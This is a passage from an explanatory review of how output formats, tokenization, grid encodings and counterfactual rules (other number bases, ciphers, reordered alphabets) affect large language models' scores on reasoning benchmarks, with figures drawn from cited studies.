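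Castillo confirmed Kurt's result for Llama-3-8B using proper plain-text prompts. GPT-4o-mini also did about equally well with and without enforced JSON on GSM8K and Last Letter. But on Shuffled Objects, it scored 95.1% in plain text and 89.8% with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 92.7% in plain text and 65.9% with the schema. Castillo tried to improve the prompts further but couldn't fully eliminate the difference.

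The near-zero scores on Last Letter are weak evidence about the effect of JSON, because the prompts left out the schema and the answers came before the reasoning. A format can still lower reasoning scores, but only for some models on some tasks.

### Changes of wording that should not matter

Tam and colleagues used nine combinations of wording because earlier researchers had found models very sensitive to trivial changes in a prompt. One of their classification tasks was a set of questions about stereotypes. Sclar and colleagues (2023) had seen scores on that task vary by up to 56% when only the formatting of the prompt changed.

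Their own results varied about as much. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for JSON on Last Letter, it averaged 25.2% with a standard deviation of 29.1 points across prompt wordings, so some wordings must have worked well and others hardly at all. Plain text was not always steadier. The same model averaged 67.2% on a sports task in plain text, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points, so a score from a single wording can easily be unrepresentative in either format.

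This sensitivity persists in newer small models. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave Last Letter to Qwen3.5-9B, a model from 2026, with three versions of the instructions, two of which differed only in sentence order. When the model had to reason inside an enforced JSON object, it averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 27 points. When it reasoned in plain text first and a second model extracted the answer under constrained decoding, the average was 89.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

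### Asking for a format against enforcing it

To separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, a researcher has to keep the prompt the same and turn constrained decoding on and off. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) did this in *The Format Tax* with six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. When a reply broke the format, they still looked for the answer in it, so few of the losses in accuracy can be grading errors.

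On average, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. The researchers also tested each combination of model, task and format for statistical significance. Of the 39 combinations with a significant effect, 36 already showed it when the researchers asked for the format without enforcing it.

Asking for a specific format seems to make answers worse by changing how much the model writes. The formatted reply was shorter than the free one in 71% of cases. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction, and this pattern was nearly the same whether or not the format was enforced.

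*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. On 200 GSM8K problems, asking three open-weight models for JSON did little harm or even helped. Enforcing the format lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, which scored 9 points lower when asked for JSON, but their maths problems were much harder than those in GSM8K. Difficulty cannot explain Llama-3.1-8B's 25-point drop, since Kurt and Castillo each enforced JSON on GSM8K with the closely related Llama-3-8B and saw almost no change. These tests used different prompts, schemas and decoding software, and no study has yet isolated which of these differences matters.

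Nguyen and colleagues argue on mathematical grounds that enforcement can't be to blame when the prompt and the reasoning are the same. If the correct answer fits the schema, constrained decoding divides its probability by a number no greater than 1, so the probability can only stay the same or rise:

P(correct answer, constrained) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(correct answer)

Here Z₁ to Z_T are the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each position in the correct answer. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the reasoning is already written. In the example of Eliza's wages, constrained decoding raised the probability of "460" from 0.08 to 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40. If the model would have reached the right answer 90% of the time after starting with "Let", its overall chance of being right without the constraint would have been 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.80, twice as high.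 Nguyen and colleagues accept that constraining the reasoning itself can either help or hurt.

In experiments on eleven open-weight models, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and the required format were the same. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4 points, came from telling the software what a valid answer looks like, for example that a Last Letter answer has exactly four letters. Such rules are useful in a product, but in a test they supply part of the solution, as Kurt's four-letter rule did.

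### Long schemas, short limits and newer models

Fan compared free text with JSON and with a control that asked for the same analysis in prose. The prose prompt requested a statement of the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of each step, just as the JSON schema did, but it imposed no format. On the hard maths problems, the average scores were:

| Model | Short free-text prompt | Same analysis in prose | Same analysis in JSON |
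|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Most of Haiku's drop was due to the token limit Fan had chosen, rather than a failure of reasoning. Nearly half of its JSON replies had hit the limit of 2,048 tokens and stopped. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku's score rose to 84.0%.

GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it made no real difference. Fan's explanation is that keeping track of brackets and fields competes with the maths. Schema length mattered a great deal. With a single reasoning field, GPT-4o-mini did about as well as in free text, so JSON punctuation by itself was not the obstacle.

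Sonnet's scores were less steady when Fan later repeated the test with the long schema. It scored only 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions hardly changed. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the company's servers, which outsiders cannot check, and kept the original figures. The drop weakens the claim that strong models can handle a demanding format without losing accuracy.

Better evidence for that claim comes from Lee and colleagues, who also tested four commercial models. When they asked for a format without enforcing it, GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points on average, but the newer GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast all gained slightly. Enforcing a format could still lower scores sharply. GPT-5.4-nano scored 88.9% on the maths problems in free text but 29.5% with enforced XML, where it sometimes wrote filler such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints"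 instead of an answer. Enforced JSON did not cause this problem, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for structured output mainly in JSON.

The strongest model in any of these studies was Claude Opus 4.7. Fan found that it scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON on problems from AIME, a maths competition for school students. The difference was seven problems out of 133, which could be chance (p = 0.09). A four-point drop on graduate-level science questions was not significant either. Fan got a significant result only by pooling the two sets of questions after seeing the data.

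If a format lowers a model's score but the model can still solve the problem, letting it solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards should restore the score. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Lee and colleagues found that a separate formatting step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting the model write out its reasoning before the formatted answer also helped, but it reduced accuracy in 11 comparisons. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had earlier combined the two steps in one reply, in which the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token that switches on the format constraint.

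This is good evidence that the models could do the maths, but some of the recovery may come from having a second chance to answer. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the two-step answers were often more accurate than free text, by 7 points for Qwen3-8B on the science questions. The second prompt repeated the task, so the model could correct its answer as well as format it.

### Following a format as a skill of its own

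When other software has to read a model's output, following the format is part of the task. *StructTest* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested this skill. Models had to write summaries with an exact number of bullet points, rename variables in a program, and produce web pages with a specified number of elements nested in a specified way. In one of the maths tasks, each question came with one of seven styles for presenting the answer, and an answer counted only if it was correct and in that style.

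Chen and colleagues argue that stating the required answer style in the prompt, and varying it from question to question, can be fairer than the usual practice of grading by one fixed phrase, which favours models trained on that phrase.

The StructTest paper reports that, across 17 models, scores on its structured-output benchmark had a correlation of more than 0.92 with both MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. The paper presents this as support for using structured output as a stand-in for general reasoning ability. But the 17 models differ greatly in quality, so the correlation mostly shows that better models do better on all three tests. It doesn't show that a particular wrong answer came from poor reasoning.

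Lee and colleagues found that constrained decoding raised the share of replies in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2% in their open-weight models, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. A grader that gave credit only for answers that were both valid and correct could have recorded a large improvement in maths despite this slight drop in accuracy. Reporting validity and accuracy separately avoids this problem and still lets users see how often the output will work.

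## Spelling, digits and puzzle grids: inputs the model receives in another form

Input formats can also cause problems. People see a word as letters, a number as digits and a puzzle grid as a picture, but a language model usually receives all of these as tokens. The conversion can hide details that are obvious to a person, such as the two r's in "berry", or add details a person never sees, such as one colour in a puzzle having a higher number than another.

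### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Most developers choose a model's tokens with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that is most common in a large collection of text, so frequent strings of letters become single tokens. Vocabularies differ between models. One possible split of "strawberry" is:

| Token | Spelling the model must recall | Number of r's |
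|---|---|---|
| "str" | s, t, r | 1 |
| "aw" | a, w | 0 |
| "berry" | b, e, r, r, y | 2 |

The model receives each token as a number that identifies it in the vocabulary, and it can't tell from the number for "berry" that the token contains two r's. To answer how many r's are in a word, the model has to recall how each token is spelled and add up the r's. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason chatbots used to answer the question confidently and wrongly.

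A model can still learn spellings indirectly, because its training text contains clues about them. In *CUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) tested this knowledge of spelling in models with 7 billion to 132 billion parameters, using tasks on common English words with four worked examples in each prompt. The models spelled out words very well and were nearly as good at joining separate letters into a word.

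The models did much worse when they had to use the spelling for another task. They often gave the wrong answer when asked whether a word contained a certain letter, but did well when asked whether a sentence contained a certain word. The sentence question is a useful control because it shows that the models understood the instruction. Edman and colleagues found the same contrast when they asked models to insert, delete, replace or swap letters in words and words in sentences. The biggest difference was for Command-R+, which scored 72.8 points lower at inserting letters into words than at inserting words into sentences.

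These models could produce the letters on request but mostly failed to use them in another task, so a lack of access to the letters doesn't fully explain their failures. The scores may be somewhat low because Edman and colleagues did not check for correct answers given in an unexpected form, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points.

### How newer models do with letters

By late 2025, leading chatbots could correctly count the r's in "strawberry", but they still made mistakes on variants of the question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini answer such variants incorrectly. Gemini failed when the word was misspelled with an extra r and a distracting remark was added in brackets. The paper also presents screenshots as evidence that developers had trained their models on the original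 question. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that such mistakes still happened but not how often.

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Several were almost perfect at saying whether a string contained a given letter, a task close to the one the 2024 models had failed. Models got better at counting all the characters in a string as they got larger. With four worked examples and no written reasoning, the Qwen3.5 models scored 69.8% with 2 billion parameters, 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. These models share an architecture, so a large improvement is possible without written reasoning or a new way of splitting words.

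Tokenization still made a difference. Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same length. Random strings contain few common letter sequences, so they break into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English. Across all tasks and settings, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. The random strings should have been harder if unfamiliar text were the main difficulty.

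Larni and colleagues also found that when models counted characters in English words without examples or written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. They attribute the drop to tokenization, but word length could also explain it, because words with more tokens are usually longer and the characters in longer words are harder to count in any form. The models were also nearly perfect on one-token words, even though a single token hides all the letters.

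Written reasoning helped some models and not others. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without it on the easier tasks. With it, Qwen3.6-27B got worse at recognizing palindromes, words that read the same backwards, falling from 95.2% to 88.6%. The hardest task was to copy out the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words. A short computer program can do this instantly, though a person would need a lot of patience. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time.

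### Why commas help with addition

Numbers have the same problem as words, and here researchers have been able to trace the errors to the way the tokens line up. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. People who write numbers with commas group the digits from the right. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, used commas to make the models' tokens follow the human grouping:

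| | Grouped from the left (no commas) | Grouped from the right (commas) |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

On the right, each group in the sum is the total of the two groups above it, plus any carry: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. On the left, the first groups add up to 1,182, and a carry makes it 1,183. That is one digit too many for a token, so the 3 moves into the next token and every digit after it shifts too.

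With eight worked examples in the prompt, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. There were only 90 problems, but the differences are large. Singh and Strouse also tested other explanations, mainly on GPT-3.5:

- Commas might help because people often write large numbers with them. But other separators, such as "#" in 8#302#080, worked nearly as well.
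- Extra tokens might give the model more room to compute. But extra spaces didn't help, and neither did separators that kept the grouping from the left.
- The problems might differ in difficulty. But accuracy had no clear relation to the number of carries.

The errors are even better evidence. In a larger set of problems, when the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either grouping. When the sum was longer than both numbers, its accuracy without commas dropped to 8.25%. In nearly all of these failures, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the example above, the fourth digit is the 3 that moved into the next token. Singh and Strouse took this regularity as a sign that the model was following a systematic but flawed procedure rather than guessing from similar sums.

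When the worked examples first rewrote the problem with commas and then solved it, the model copied this method and did nearly as well as when the researchers supplied the commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped much less. The improvement from rewriting the problem is stronger evidence of a hidden ability than a better score on a multiple-choice version of a test, because commas give no information about the answer and the model can add them itself.

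The problem was smaller in GPT-4's June 2023 version but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, released that November. Developers can prevent this kind of misalignment by giving every digit its own token, as the makers of PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama did.

### Whether tokens excuse the mistake

When a test is meant to measure whether a model can count, the tokens are an auxiliary demand. A fairer test would write the word as "s t r a w b e r r y", which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model still gets the number of r's wrong, the tokens don't explain the error. Similarly, GPT-3.5's success with commas shows that it could add seven-digit numbers, so its failures without them are poor evidence that it couldn't.

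But people do ask chatbots for crossword answers, alliterative poems and headlines that fit a character limit. Handling letters is the task in these cases, so a wrong answer is still a failure, however the model's vocabulary was built. Knowing about tokens helps a user predict which requests will go wrong, but it doesn't make the replies more reliable.

Tokens don't fully explain these failures. The models in Edman and colleagues' study could spell, and GPT-3.5 could rewrite a number with commas, but they didn't do so when it would have helped. Singh and Strouse had to demonstrate the method in the prompt. A person who finds a sum confusing will often rewrite it without being told to. Recognizing that a problem needs rewriting is also an ability, and these models lacked it or at least didn't use it. A model that spells the word out first, or writes a line of code to count the letters, gets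 around the problem its tokens cause and gives the user what they need.

### Puzzle grids as text

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are collections of puzzles meant to test whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. In the format described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each puzzle usually has about three pairs of grids, showing a pattern before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid of up to 30 rows and 30 columns. Every cell of the answer must be right, and the solver gets two attempts.

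People see the grids as coloured squares, but models usually receive them as rows of digits from 0 to 9, with each digit standing for a colour. This makes some shapes much harder for models to recognize than others. A person sees both horizontal and vertical lines at a glance. In the text version of a grid ten cells wide, the cells of a horizontal line come one after another, but each cell of a vertical line is ten places after the previous one.

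Xu (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, found that writing a grid as a sequence of text affected how well GPT-4 could identify the objects in it. GPT-4 did better on puzzles with a single row of cells, where the parts of an object are always next to each other in the text. When an outside program first listed the objects in each grid, GPT-4 solved nearly twice as many ordinary ARC puzzles and scored almost perfectly on the one-row puzzles.

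The improvement shows that finding objects in rows of digits was a serious obstacle for GPT-4. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could have solved the puzzles by itself, because picking out the objects is part of what ARC is supposed to test. Giving the model a list of objects therefore solves part of the puzzle for it, whereas adding commas to a sum doesn't do any of the addition. The one-row puzzles are a cleaner test in that respect, although they are also simpler.

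Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, presented puzzles as pictures, the easiest format for people, to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V did substantially worse than GPT-4 did with text.

### Right grids and right rules

A correct grid doesn't show how a model reached it, and a solver who understood the rule may still get the grid wrong through a slip. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked for the rule as well as the grid. They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with text and with images, on ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They then read the models' rules and sorted them into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the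 examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Colours have numbers only in the text format, so someone looking at the picture would never have thought of sorting by them.

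The table gives the results when the models could also write and run Python code. The figures for intended rules in text are calculated from the researchers' data.

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

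Given the puzzles as text, o3 got slightly more grids right than people, who got 73% right. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain, because the researchers couldn't classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. Excluding those raises it to 9%, still far below o3's.

Beger and colleagues conclude that when models receive text, accuracy can overstate what they understand. The table supports this for o3 and Gemini but not for Claude, which stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid. Some of Claude's correct grids came from unintended rules, but it also stated the intended rule for nearly 30% of the grids it got wrong. Some of its grids were marked wrong only because of their format. When the researchers accepted grids with extra brackets or different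 separators, Claude's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 59.2% with Python and from 60.2% to 72.5% without it.

With images, accuracy understated the ability of all three models. Gemini found the intended rule for nearly a quarter of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 6%. This gap arose because many replies had the wrong grid size, misplaced objects or confused colours. These visual errors affected about half of o3's replies and over three quarters of Gemini's. Access to Python raised o3's accuracy with images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing software, but made no real difference with text.

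With images instead of text, o3 scored 46 points lower on correct grids but only 17 points lower on intended rules, so most of its loss came after it had found the rule. Claude scored 48 points lower on grids and 43 lower on rules, so it usually didn't find the intended rule. It may have misread the examples too badly for any reasoning to help, or it may have reasoned worse about pictures, but the scores don't show which.

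The comparison with people isn't entirely fair either. People looked at pictures and coloured in their answers with an editing tool, while the models had to convert the colours into a grid of numbers. Nobody has tested whether people given only digits would also use the colour numbers.

Whether an unintended rule counts against a model depends on the rule. The rule about colour numbers fails as soon as someone renumbers the colours. But in an example Beger and colleagues give from the "inside and outside" puzzles, Gemini checked whether empty cells connected to the edge of the grid. That is close to a mathematician's definition of "outside", and it should work for most shapes. Millière and Rathkopf accept a method if it is general enough, so by their standard it would be a mistake to mark this one down for being unlike a person's rule. Beger and colleagues say explicitly that unintended rules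 aren't incorrect, so their 27% for o3 measures how often it departed from the intended idea, not how often it failed to understand the puzzle.

The rules are also only the models' own accounts of how they solved the puzzles. In over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the grid matched the stated rule, so the rules weren't arbitrary. But a model could have found the answer another way and come up with the rule afterwards.

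### When an unusual format becomes familiar

When ARC came out in 2019, rows of digits were an odd way to present a picture puzzle. Since then, hundreds of puzzles have been public in that form, along with many papers and programs about them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competition, noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's usual colour code in its reasoning, such as 6 for magenta, although the prompt had never given it. A model couldn't work out the code from a grid of digits, so Gemini must have learned it in training.

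Gemini could have learned the code from the public puzzles alone, so this doesn't mean that it had seen the secret test puzzles. But the format was no longer new to it. Chollet and colleagues argue that models' reasoning still depends on how well their training covered a subject, and that this creates new forms of contamination even when the test questions stay private.

Beger and colleagues estimated how much the familiar format helped by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!", "&" and "@" and leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They concluded that training on ARC had made the model too dependent on the digits, so its usual scores overestimated its more general ability.

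That explanation is plausible, but the experiment was small and the result could have other causes. The puzzles were public, so GPT-5.2 may have seen some of them with digits during training. The tokenizer may also have split the symbols less conveniently. A better test would be to reassign the usual digits to different colours, which would break the familiar code without changing the kind of token. GPT-5.2 also still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, which it couldn't have done by relying on the colour numbers alone.

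Testing models on new puzzles in the old format can show whether they had merely memorized the public ones. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles from the same 16 concepts and gave them to open-weight models as rows of digits. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the answer grids right, so memorized puzzles can't be the main reason for good scores with text.

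Each of these puzzles had ten test grids, and no model got all ten right on more than 24% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to apply a rule consistently. But a single copying error in any of the ten grids would also make a model fail the puzzle. If a model always found the right rule and wrote out each grid correctly 90% of the time, it would get all ten right on only about 35% of the puzzles (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), assuming its errors were independent.

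## Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules: other number bases, ciphers and reordered alphabets

In counterfactual tasks, a model has to do something familiar under an unusual rule, such as adding in base 9. Someone who understands addition should be able to do this after a brief explanation. Because the questions are short and plain, a model's defenders have a harder time blaming the test than when a failure comes from a missing bracket or a badly split number. Many models that did well under the usual rule did much worse under the new one, and this is the best evidence critics have that failing an odd version of a task can reveal a real limit.

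### Adding in base 9

In base 10, ten units make one in the next column. In base 9, the largest digit is 8 and nine units make one in the next column. Here is 27 + 35 in base 9:

1. In the units column, 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine with three left over. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. In the nines column, 2 + 3 + 1 is six. Write 6.

In base 9, 27 + 35 = 63, since 27 is twenty-five (2 × 9 + 7), 35 is thirty-two, and 63 is fifty-seven. A model that ignored the new rule would answer 62, which is also a valid base-9 number. The only change from base 10 is carrying at nine instead of ten. The problem is written with the same digits in both bases, so tokenization can't explain a difference in scores.

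*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 1,000 two-digit sums in each of several bases. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. Without that instruction, it got 100% and 23.4%.

The researchers also checked whether the models understood the rule by asking which number comes next. In base 9, for example, 30 comes after 28. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right. The other three models got between 47.5% and 77%, so their scores on base-9 sums, all under 10%, may partly reflect confusion about the rule. That explanation doesn't work well for GPT-4, which would have got about 81% of the sums right if it had handled each of the two columns correctly 90% of the time.

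Wu and colleagues then put worked examples in the prompt. These are GPT-4's scores, all with step-by-step reasoning:

| Base | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 79.7% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 25.7% | 68.4% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 88.7% |

One example can hardly have taught GPT-4 base-8 addition from scratch, so its first score of 60.2% understated what it could do. Harder arithmetic can't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse in base 9, which lies between two bases that it handled almost perfectly after one example. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11 when they answered without examples or step-by-step reasoning, and Wu and colleagues point out that 8 and 16 are more common. They suspect that a single example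 lowered scores in bases 11 and 16 because those bases use letters as extra digits.

GPT-4's scores are what one would expect from a method that works best on familiar numbers. GPT-4 could still have had a general method for carrying that memorized base-10 sums interfered with, as memorized answers did in the small network trained on clock arithmetic. But researchers found the general method in that network by looking inside it, and for GPT-4 there are only the scores.

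### Other changed rules

Wu and colleagues altered eleven tasks in all. The table shows GPT-4's results on four others. Where the researchers tested it both with and without step-by-step reasoning, the table gives the result with it. The last column shows GPT-4's score on simple questions about the changed rule.

| Task | Change | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what a program returns | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
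| Decide whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Give the coordinates of three objects | North and south swap | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The chess result is the hardest to explain away. GPT-4 could always say where the knights and bishops started, but it judged the openings barely better than chance. The programming result is less clear, because a program may look up many items and occasional errors add up, as they did in the puzzles with ten test grids each. A model can therefore understand the new rule fairly well and still fail most long programs.

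Some altered tasks may also be harder than the originals. In one, the model had to give a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the tune in its usual key and then convert the note, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues accept that this could lower scores, but say that needing the usual key may itself be a sign of overfitting to it.

An unusual rule doesn't always make a task harder. PaLM-2's score for giving coordinates rose from 84% to 95% when north and south were swapped. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many programs in which the vertical axis points down. If so, the difficulty depends on how familiar the rule is to the model, which may differ from how familiar it is to people.

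Most scores under changed rules were above chance, and models that did well under the usual rule tended to do well under the new one. Wu and colleagues don't conclude that the models only recited. They describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum.

### Ciphers and improbable answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "omf". The procedure is the same, but people on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, so it appears much more often in models' training data. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses shift ciphers as its main example of how a model's training affects which tasks are hard for it.

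*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses shift ciphers to separate three influences on performance that normally go together. If a model decodes each letter by stepping through the alphabet and sometimes makes a mistake, it should get steadily worse as the shift grows, because each extra step is another chance for error. If it relies on memory, it should do unusually well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common online. If it guesses part of the message from context, it should do better when the hidden message is an ordinary sentence than when it is a strange one. The study found that all three influences affect how well models do with chain of thought, so their performance reflects both reasoning and memorization.

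The effect of an improbable answer is easy to miss in a normal test. A model may correctly decode only the more natural of two messages, even when both have the same length and shift and so need the same work. This effect is hard to call an auxiliary demand, because the test requires nothing extra. A decoder that works only on predictable messages is also of little use for the messages people most need to decode.

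### Analogies in a reordered alphabet

Researchers have argued longest over letter-string analogies, puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying how people see similarities. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m.

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of these puzzles. Hodel and West (2023), in a commentary titled *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was drawing on similar sequences in its training data, so they shuffled the alphabet into an order that began x y l k w b f z t n.

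In an alphabet reordered so that n comes right after t and s right after c, if b f z t changes to b f z n, then p d i c should change to p d i s, because the last letter moves forward one place. Someone who slipped back into the normal alphabet might answer p d i d.

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic version. They moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested people as well as models. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the normal one, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse when letters were moved and much worse with symbols.

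But GPT-4 was nearly perfect when Lewis and Mitchell gave it one of the new alphabets and asked which letter came before or after another. It seemed to understand the new order but couldn't use it in the puzzles.

### Was the difficulty only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet also requires counting. To see that a letter has moved on by one or two places, the model has to work out positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models count badly. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were at most two places apart in either direction.

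They then gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In the example above, code can turn b f z t into 6 7 8 9 and b f z n into 6 7 8 10. The last number goes up by one, so the target p d i c changes from 21 22 23 24 to 21 22 23 25, and the letter at position 25 is s.

Without code, GPT-4 scored 21.7%. With code, it did about as well as people (no significant difference, p = 0.92). When the researchers told the version with code not to use it, the score fell back to 22.5%. GPT-4 did somewhat better when it could write out its reasoning without code, but still significantly worse than people or GPT-4 with code. In Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the results were nearly the same with a newly shuffled alphabet, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized the puzzles.

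The average hides large differences between types of puzzle. These counts come from the error tables in the preprint, which cover 120 puzzles solved with code:

| Type of puzzle | Correct | Errors that fit another valid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Move the last letter forward | 19 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 of 20 | 1 of 2 |
| Move the first letter back | 16 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| Extend the sequence | 11 of 20 | 0 of 9 |
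| Put the letters in order | 6 of 20 | 6 of 14 |
| Replace a letter that doesn't belong | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

GPT-4 got 70 of the 120 right, or 58%. The zero in the last row looks worse than it is, since most of those answers followed another rule that fitted the example. For instance, if x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the intended rule is to put the letters in alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters also works. People often made the same kind of error.

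All nine of GPT-4's failures to extend a sequence came from the ten puzzles in which the added letter was two places after the last one. In those nine, GPT-4 didn't use code to measure the distance and answered as if it were one. In the tenth, it used code and answered correctly. This supports the claim that counting was the obstacle, although GPT-4 also failed to identify when it needed to count.

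Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that the puzzles don't require knowing each letter's position, since one can see that s follows c in the reordered alphabet without knowing that c is the 24th letter. They add that they wanted to test understanding of what "next" means in a new order, so code that turns letters into numbers avoids the test.

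They are right about puzzles in which a letter moves one place, since GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter. But the model must first notice that n comes right after t in the puzzle's alphabet, and GPT-4's 10.8% on distances suggests that it was bad at this. The two results come from different versions of GPT-4 with different alphabets and prompts, so they don't settle the matter. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) complicates it further, because the models it tested did worse than children on puzzles with unfamiliar alphabets and struggled even to name the next or previous letter when given the whole alphabet.

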